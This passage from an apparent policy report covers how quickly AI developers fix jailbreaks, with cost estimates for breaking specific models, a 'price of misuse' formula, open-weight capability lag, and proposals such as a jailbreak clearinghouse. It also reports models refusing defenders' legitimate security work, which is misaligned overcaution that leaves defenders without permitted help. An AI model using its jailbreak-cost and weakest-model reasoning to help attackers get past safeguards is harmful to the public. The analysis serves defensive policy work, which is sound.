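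Outside pressure had a limited effect at first. On 9 January, Albergotti wrote in *Why AI could mark the end of Big Tech's invincibility* (2026) that Grok had faced few consequences, although the EU and the UK were investigating. In July, Mindgard reported a jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the jailbreak still worked for Mindgard's researchers, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. The refusals suggest that Grok had some protection by then, though Mindgard said that repeated attempts could get past it.

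US government restrictions also put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they probably don't explain a lead that goes back to 2025. The government restricted access to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 shortly before FAR.AI tested them, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came out before the restrictions, did equally well, although the companies may have strengthened those models' safeguards in June too.

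Cooperation with testers is a more likely explanation. Both companies had worked with Davies' team in 2025. But it's hard to separate cause from effect, because a company that already takes safeguards seriously is also more likely to invite people to try to break them.

Regulation explains even less of the gap. All four companies in FAR.AI's test are American and sell to many of the same customers, so they face broadly similar laws. Strict rules might raise the minimum level of safety for everyone, but they can't easily explain why one company is far ahead of another.

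### Which gaps are growing?

The evidence best supports the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed ahead of SpaceXAI in resisting jailbreaks. They led on both model generations in *aiXamine*'s adaptive test and on both in FAR.AI's. Evidence that the gap is growing is weaker and varies by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Are developers drifting apart? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
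| Biological weapons | Probably yes in 2025, as the best safeguards improved. Grok 4.5 may since have caught up somewhat. | Fairly weak: UK AISI compared unnamed models, and FAR.AI's judges missed many successes in biology |
| Chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | There was a large gap in July 2026, and Grok's newer version did nothing to close it. | Good for the gap, weak for a trend |
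| Cyber attacks | The gap was also large, and a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to find. | Good for the gap, weak for a trend |
| Hateful and extremist content | Claude and Grok were far apart in January 2026, but the trend is unknown. | One test, with contested criteria |
| Sexual images | Grok had serious failures in January and July 2026, but nobody has published a comparable test of its rivals over time. | Weak: news reports about one company |
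| Prompt injection | The spread was very wide in December 2026, with Google in the lead. The trend is unknown. | Good for the spread, none for a trend |

The gap also depends on the attacker's skill. UK testers got past Fable 5's launch safeguards within hours, so an expert may find the best-protected models only somewhat harder to break than the rest. Someone who can only combine published techniques could have broken Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars, but would probably have failed against Claude or GPT.

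## Does a slow developer undo the work of a fast one?

If one company blocks a jailbreak within days and a rival takes months, someone who wants help with a cyber attack can use the rival's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends largely on the weakest frontier models that attackers can access. FAR.AI offers this as a judgement and gives no data on how often attackers switch models.

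A slow developer can undo a fast one's work against jailbreaks because attackers choose which model to use, so one slow fix may put everyone at risk. This is mostly not true of prompt injection, where the victim has already chosen the product and a slow fix mainly harms the developer's own customers. For example, Microsoft's fix for HashJack protected users of its own browser even though Google left the flaw in Chrome.

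### The price of misuse

The argument can be written as a formula. If C(m) is the cost of breaking model m, then for any harmful task:

price of misuse = the lowest C(m) among all models capable enough to do the task

FAR.AI's cost estimates, which assume an attacker who tries random combinations of known techniques, give these prices:

| Models capable enough for the task | Cheapest one to break | Price of misuse |
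|---|---|---|
| All four | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| All except Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Over $14,000 |

If all four models can do the task, Anthropic could make Claude ten times harder to break and the price would still be $58. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Claude's level, the price would rise only to $278, because attackers could use Gemini instead. The price would pass $14,000 only if Google improved its safeguards too.

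The price also depends on the attacker's aim. Breaking Grok 4.5 for cyber attacks alone cost $24, while breaking it for biology would probably cost more than $58.

An open-weight model that can do the task lowers the attacker's costs further, because anyone can cheaply remove its refusals. The attacker then pays little more than the cost of running the model.

Suppose a jailbreak works on three equally capable models, and their developers fix it after 5, 20 and 90 days. Attackers can use it on at least one of the models for 90 days. If the fastest developer cut its time from 5 days to 1, its own model would be safer, but attackers would still have 90 days to use the jailbreak elsewhere.

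### How much delay can good safeguards buy?

Some tasks require the strongest models. If those models have good safeguards, attackers may have to wait until a less protected model catches up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

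For cyber attacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the leaders in cyber ability, so its lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

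By October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap has widened since July.

A frontier model with strong safeguards may therefore delay attackers by several months, but slow fixes shorten that delay. If the model has a four-month lead and a jailbreak works for 30 days, attackers have access for a quarter of the lead.

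A closed model with weak safeguards could end the delay much sooner than an open-weight model could. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5.5, released two months later, scored 158.2. The difference is well within the margin of error. For any task on which the two models really are equally capable, GPT-5.5's safeguards caused no delay.

### What defenders can do with the time

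UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic gave vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About 200 organisations eventually took part, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, and by late May participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

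Some of the Firefox bugs described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) were sandbox escapes. These let an attacker who has taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages break into its more privileged parts. Fuzzing, which tests a program with large amounts of unusual input, rarely finds such bugs, but Mozilla reports that AI analysis checks for them much more thoroughly.

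Fixing the flaws can take most of the available time. If a company received a report on the first day of a four-month lead and took 119 days, the longest yearly median in the Zero Day Initiative's records, it would finish about a day before the lead ended.

Releasing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them without help. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. That was about six months after Anthropic previewed Mythos, roughly the lag expected from the cyber tests. Defenders therefore also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' computers.

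Publishers of open weights can lengthen the delay slightly by testing a model's safety before release. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before it released the weights of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had advanced too far for limits on one company's model to matter. The test results suggest that his claim was a few months premature. But UK AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

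### Why attackers might not use the weakest model

The formula assumes that attackers know what each model costs to break. Many won't, and even the public rankings differ on models such as Grok. Still, a public ranking is as useful to attackers as to buyers, and at these prices an attacker could try several models.

Switching models also takes effort and carries risk. Attackers may have built their tools around one model, and each new account and failed attempt gives another company a chance to notice them. On FAR.AI's figures, breaking Claude costs nearly $14,000 more than breaking Grok, so staying with Claude would make sense only if the effort and risk of switching outweighed that saving. Gemini and Grok are only $220 apart, so a small inconvenience could be enough to keep an attacker from switching between them.

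The assumption about capability is the weakest, because models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in the harm they can do. GPT-5.5 scored only two points higher than GPT-5.4 on Epoch's general index, but UK AISI counted its improvement on cyber tasks among the largest it had seen. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, although a SecureWorld headline said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting known flaws in Chrome.

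The relevant row of the price table therefore depends on the crime. Almost any model can write a convincing phishing email, so safeguards at the best-protected companies do little to limit the supply of such emails. Far fewer models can write a new exploit for a modern browser.

### Do attackers switch in practice?

Developers' reports on misuse offer some evidence that attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that it "increasingly" disrupted people who seemed to do so. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. These attackers already had another model to turn to, but using different models for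 different jobs isn't the same as switching after a refusal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). This is consistent with the weakest-model argument, but a simpler explanation is that Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of those nine months, and Mythos models were available only to selected organisations. Attackers may also have misused Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

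Several of the attackers changed accounts and kept using Claude. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys (the codes that give paying customers access) stolen from Anthropic's customers. Another criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, none of which worked. These attackers cared enough about capability to take risks for a particular model, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight one for free.

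In another case, the attacker stayed with Claude after a refusal and accepted less than they wanted. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for a version that cited anonymous sources. FAR.AI lists settling for less as one possible result of a refusal, along with getting caught and finding a weaker model.

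OpenAI found that two Chinese influence operations had used VPNs to get around its regional block and use ChatGPT, even though capable Chinese models were available to them. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the company says it can't tell why. Habit or ChatGPT's better English would be enough to explain the choice.

All this evidence has the same limitation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring. An attacker who gives up and one who switches from Claude to a private copy of GLM look the same in Anthropic's records. The cases therefore show that some attackers stay with well-protected models, but not how many leave.

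### When defenders get refused

Strict safeguards can also drive away legitimate users, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the investigation required submitting real attack commands to an AI model, from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

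*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that had similar trouble. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company has an interest because it hosts open-weight models, but its disclosure is more cautious. There, the company advises others to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

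The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a hospital, so its success is weak evidence of how most organisations would cope.

In posts reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks concluded more broadly that US companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. The price formula supports his conclusion where the other model is as good, because blocking the task then stops few determined attackers and inconveniences defenders. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning in June, when it found that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's demonstration. But Sacks' example was a single developer's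 claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after the US models refused, and fixing bugs is a different task from exploiting them. Kimi K3 is still well behind on exploits, so a US company that blocks exploit development may be delaying attackers.

A developer can also keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI runs such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in, according to Open Source For You (2026). By then Hugging Face had done its analysis with GLM-5.2.

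## Which rules and shared institutions could speed up slow responses?

If attackers move to whichever capable model is easiest to break, speeding up the slowest developers would protect people more than speeding up the fastest. Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois give some developers a deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but none requires developers to fix a jailbreak within a set number of days.

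### What the law requires

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline to report | Deadline to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No set number of days |
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
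| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as California | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None |

The three state laws share most of their wording, which began with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed. All three require a report only after a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

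- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and people die or suffer injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and people die or suffer injury.
- A model deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

A catastrophic risk means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

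California's list of incidents that developers must report does not include newly discovered jailbreaks. A developer could learn that a universal jailbreak makes its model give out weapons instructions and not have to tell the state unless someone used those instructions to cause a disaster. The law was already in force when Amazon warned officials about Fable 5, but the demonstration hurt nobody, so Anthropic probably did not have to report it.

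Under the definition, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". So a criminal who directed a jailbroken model step by step might cause a billion dollars of damage without the developer having to report the incident.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it gains less by delaying a formal conclusion.

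The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm, since a single death can count as a serious incident. Article 55 requires developers to report such incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act also requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power comes closer to forcing a fix than anything in the other three laws, but the Commission has to investigate before using it.

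State law could also enforce a repair deadline that a company set for itself. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they must comply with it. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. If a company promised in its framework to block severe jailbreaks within seven days, missing that deadline could lead to a fine.

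That threat also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, down from $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

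The public won't learn much about response times from these laws either. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated figures, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public can also report incidents, but the agencies have to review only the reports that developers send.

### Developers outside the rules

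The states' computing threshold probably excludes most smaller developers. As a rough guide, training takes six operations for each parameter that a model uses on each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a company trains an open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a fifth of the states' threshold but above the EU's. The company would have to report serious incidents in Europe but would have no obligations to the three states, even if its model easily gave dangerous answers. Publishing the weights for free would not exempt it from the EU's systemic-risk duties.

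The revenue threshold exempts some well-known companies from penalties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for example, was about a fifth of the $500 million. If it trained a model above the computing threshold while its revenue stayed that low, it would have to report incidents, but California and New York couldn't fine it for not reporting them, because those fines apply only to large frontier developers.

New York's rules for frontier developers don't cover companies that only host, license or build on models that others developed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For an open-weight model, the companies that host it are often the only ones that can block a new attack on most of the copies people use.

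New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it, so the law might cover a Chinese company whose weights New Yorkers can download. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

California's legislators left out smaller companies to avoid burdening them, but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. But a bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

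### The federal clearinghouse and early testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to create a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of flaws and helps get them fixed. According to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), the clearinghouse is meant to identify and repair software vulnerabilities.

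The clearinghouse's purpose doesn't obviously include jailbreaks, but it could still limit the damage from slow jailbreak fixes. If software makers patch vulnerabilities sooner, an attacker who breaks a model's safeguards will find fewer to exploit.

The order also invites developers to let the government see certain new models up to 30 days before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Thirty days may be enough to find and fix a jailbreak, but only if testers find it early. If a fix takes 19 days, about as long as Anthropic may have needed for its June classifier, a jailbreak found on day 2 would be fixed by day 21, leaving nine days for a retest. One found after day 11 would not be fixed within the 30 days.

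Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government instead used export controls against Fable 5, so developers can't assume that a voluntary arrangement will limit what the government does in a dispute.

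When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, with its technical staff on hand. It also promised to show officials its threat reports before publication, provide computing power for joint research and take part in the clearinghouse. These are one company's promises, and Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

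CAISI has continued to test models since June, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It is unclear how far the government has got with the clearinghouse, or whether it would accept jailbreak reports.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | Which delay it would shorten | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks | Time to report and time to assess; publishing repair times would also put pressure on time to mitigate | Outside researchers, and developers that now hear late |
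| A standing US government process | Time to assess | Officials, and developers whose models have dangerous abilities |
| FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC | Time to report | Researchers without contacts, and companies without a reporting channel |
| The Minimal Standard for Safeguards | None directly, but fewer known attacks would need fixing after release | Developers with weak safeguards, and their customers |

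Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to accept jailbreak reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies built fixes, then publish them and receive credit and a bounty funded by the companies. The organisation would also publish how long each model's fixes took.

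Notifying all affected companies at the same time could save weeks. In the CERT/CC case, X received notice 33 days after the first five companies. Assessing reports more accurately could also save time, since Perplexity took 72 days to treat the HashJack report as serious. But an intermediary, Bugcrowd, caused part of that delay, and a central clearinghouse that made a similar mistake could delay every company's fix at once.

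The organisation also couldn't force anyone to act. CERT/CC has coordinated software fixes since 1988, yet it recorded no statement from six of the seven companies it contacted about the jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers. He reports that these developers listen but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

Publishing repair times might embarrass slow companies into responding faster, but only if everyone measures them the same way. If the measurement ended at the first partial fix, companies would have a reason to rush out weak filters. It would be better to end it when an independent tester confirms that the fix also blocks variants of the attack.

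FLARE-AI is less ambitious but already exists. Researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released it in July 2026 as an open-source tool that passes reports directly to CERT/CC. It could help most with reports to vendors that have no reporting channel, as was true of 96 of the 264 that Piao and colleagues studied. Like CERT/CC, it depends on developers choosing to respond.

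CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, judge severity, share findings across the government and decide when to allow publication. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. CNAS wants them to judge severity by four things:

- how many kinds of request the jailbreak unlocks
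- whether it keeps working through long conversations and agent tasks
- how dangerous the unlocked material is
- how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

Anthropic's severity scale covers much the same ground, but it scores the effort an attacker needs and has no separate score for long tasks.

Since the agencies would test each attack on models from across the industry, a small developer could learn that its model was vulnerable without running the tests itself, provided the agencies told it. The NSA spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might have reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that works on a foreign company's model. Users could also wait longer to hear of a problem if the government controlled publication.

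FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand. Version 1.0 covers popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models most need testing. A purchasing requirement would give Google and SpaceXAI a commercial reason to block attacks that their rivals already block. The standard wouldn't help with a new attack class until FAR.AI added it, so it would mainly help slow developers catch up.

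### Can small companies afford faster responses?

Every new duty takes staff time, and small companies have the least of it. A company with one safety engineer might spend more time on compliance than on fixing jailbreaks.

Supporters of wider rules can answer that even the cheapest duties would be useful. California already requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a way to contact it. A similar rule for smaller developers, with a duty to reply, would cost far less than an annual audit and would address the kind of silence Mindgard met when it wrote to Moonshot. A clearinghouse could take over grading reports, and large companies could pay for it, just as New York will charge large frontier developers for administering its law.

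This would shorten the time to acknowledge and assess a report. A small company would still have to build and deploy the fix, unless a host or guard-model supplier did it first.

### Could the stored attacks leak?

A clearinghouse would attract attackers because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, including some not yet fixed. One break-in could give an attacker more jailbreaks than years of searching would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared data for training classifiers, which would make it an even more attractive target.

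The clearinghouse's rules would limit access by requiring identity checks for everyone who submits a report and by restricting what people may disclose. These rules guard against careless or dishonest participants, but not against a hacker who breaks into the system. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage from a break-in by deleting full prompts once developers had deployed fixes, though testers would then have less material for checking later models. Deletion after a fix would not be enough for open-weight models, because the attack would still work on old copies.

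Leaving researchers without a proper reporting channel is also risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no developer offers a legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Others may publish in frustration, as an independent researcher recently did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse would probably be safer than either outcome, but it would need much stronger protection than an ordinary bounty inbox.

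### Rushed fixes and shared weaknesses

A legal deadline to fix jailbreaks could make false positives worse, because a company facing a fine would have a strong incentive to choose the quickest fix, however much harmless work it blocked. Anthropic's June classifier blocked harmless work even without a legal deadline.

A rule could set a short deadline for a temporary measure and a longer one for a fix that meets limits on both successful attacks and false positives. It would also need to exempt minor jailbreaks. Otherwise, developers would have to rush to block material that anyone can get from a weaker model, and defenders would lose useful tools for little benefit.

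Shared defences could all fail together. If many companies train their classifiers on the same examples, the classifiers may miss the same attacks. But the CERT/CC jailbreaks showed that the industry has common weaknesses even without a shared standard.

The Minimal Standard partly avoids this problem because it specifies which attacks a model must withstand and leaves the choice of defence to the developer. FAR.AI also keeps some of its attacks private, so developers can't train against the whole test. Sharing training data is riskier, but the companies that would rely on it most have weak safeguards now. A common blind spot is reasonable for them to accept if the shared data stops most known attacks. Companies with stronger safeguards could use the data to supplement their own.

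### Acting before the severity is clear

Faster reporting to governments could also lead officials to act on poor information. CNAS notes that the severity of Amazon's jailbreak was still disputed when the Commerce Department ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. It argues that a standing process would give officials a reliable assessment to work from.

Officials can reasonably object that they can't always wait for testing. If a jailbreak let people attack hospitals or power grids, these would be exposed while the testing went on. Officials could first take limited, temporary steps, such as asking the developer to tighten its classifiers or restrict high-risk functions to verified users, and save a full shutdown for cases where testers have confirmed serious harm.

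The June order may also have made companies more cautious about what they report. A developer that finds a jailbreak of its own model now has a reason to fix it quietly or avoid writing it down. A government process that depends on voluntary reports will work only if developers expect a measured response.
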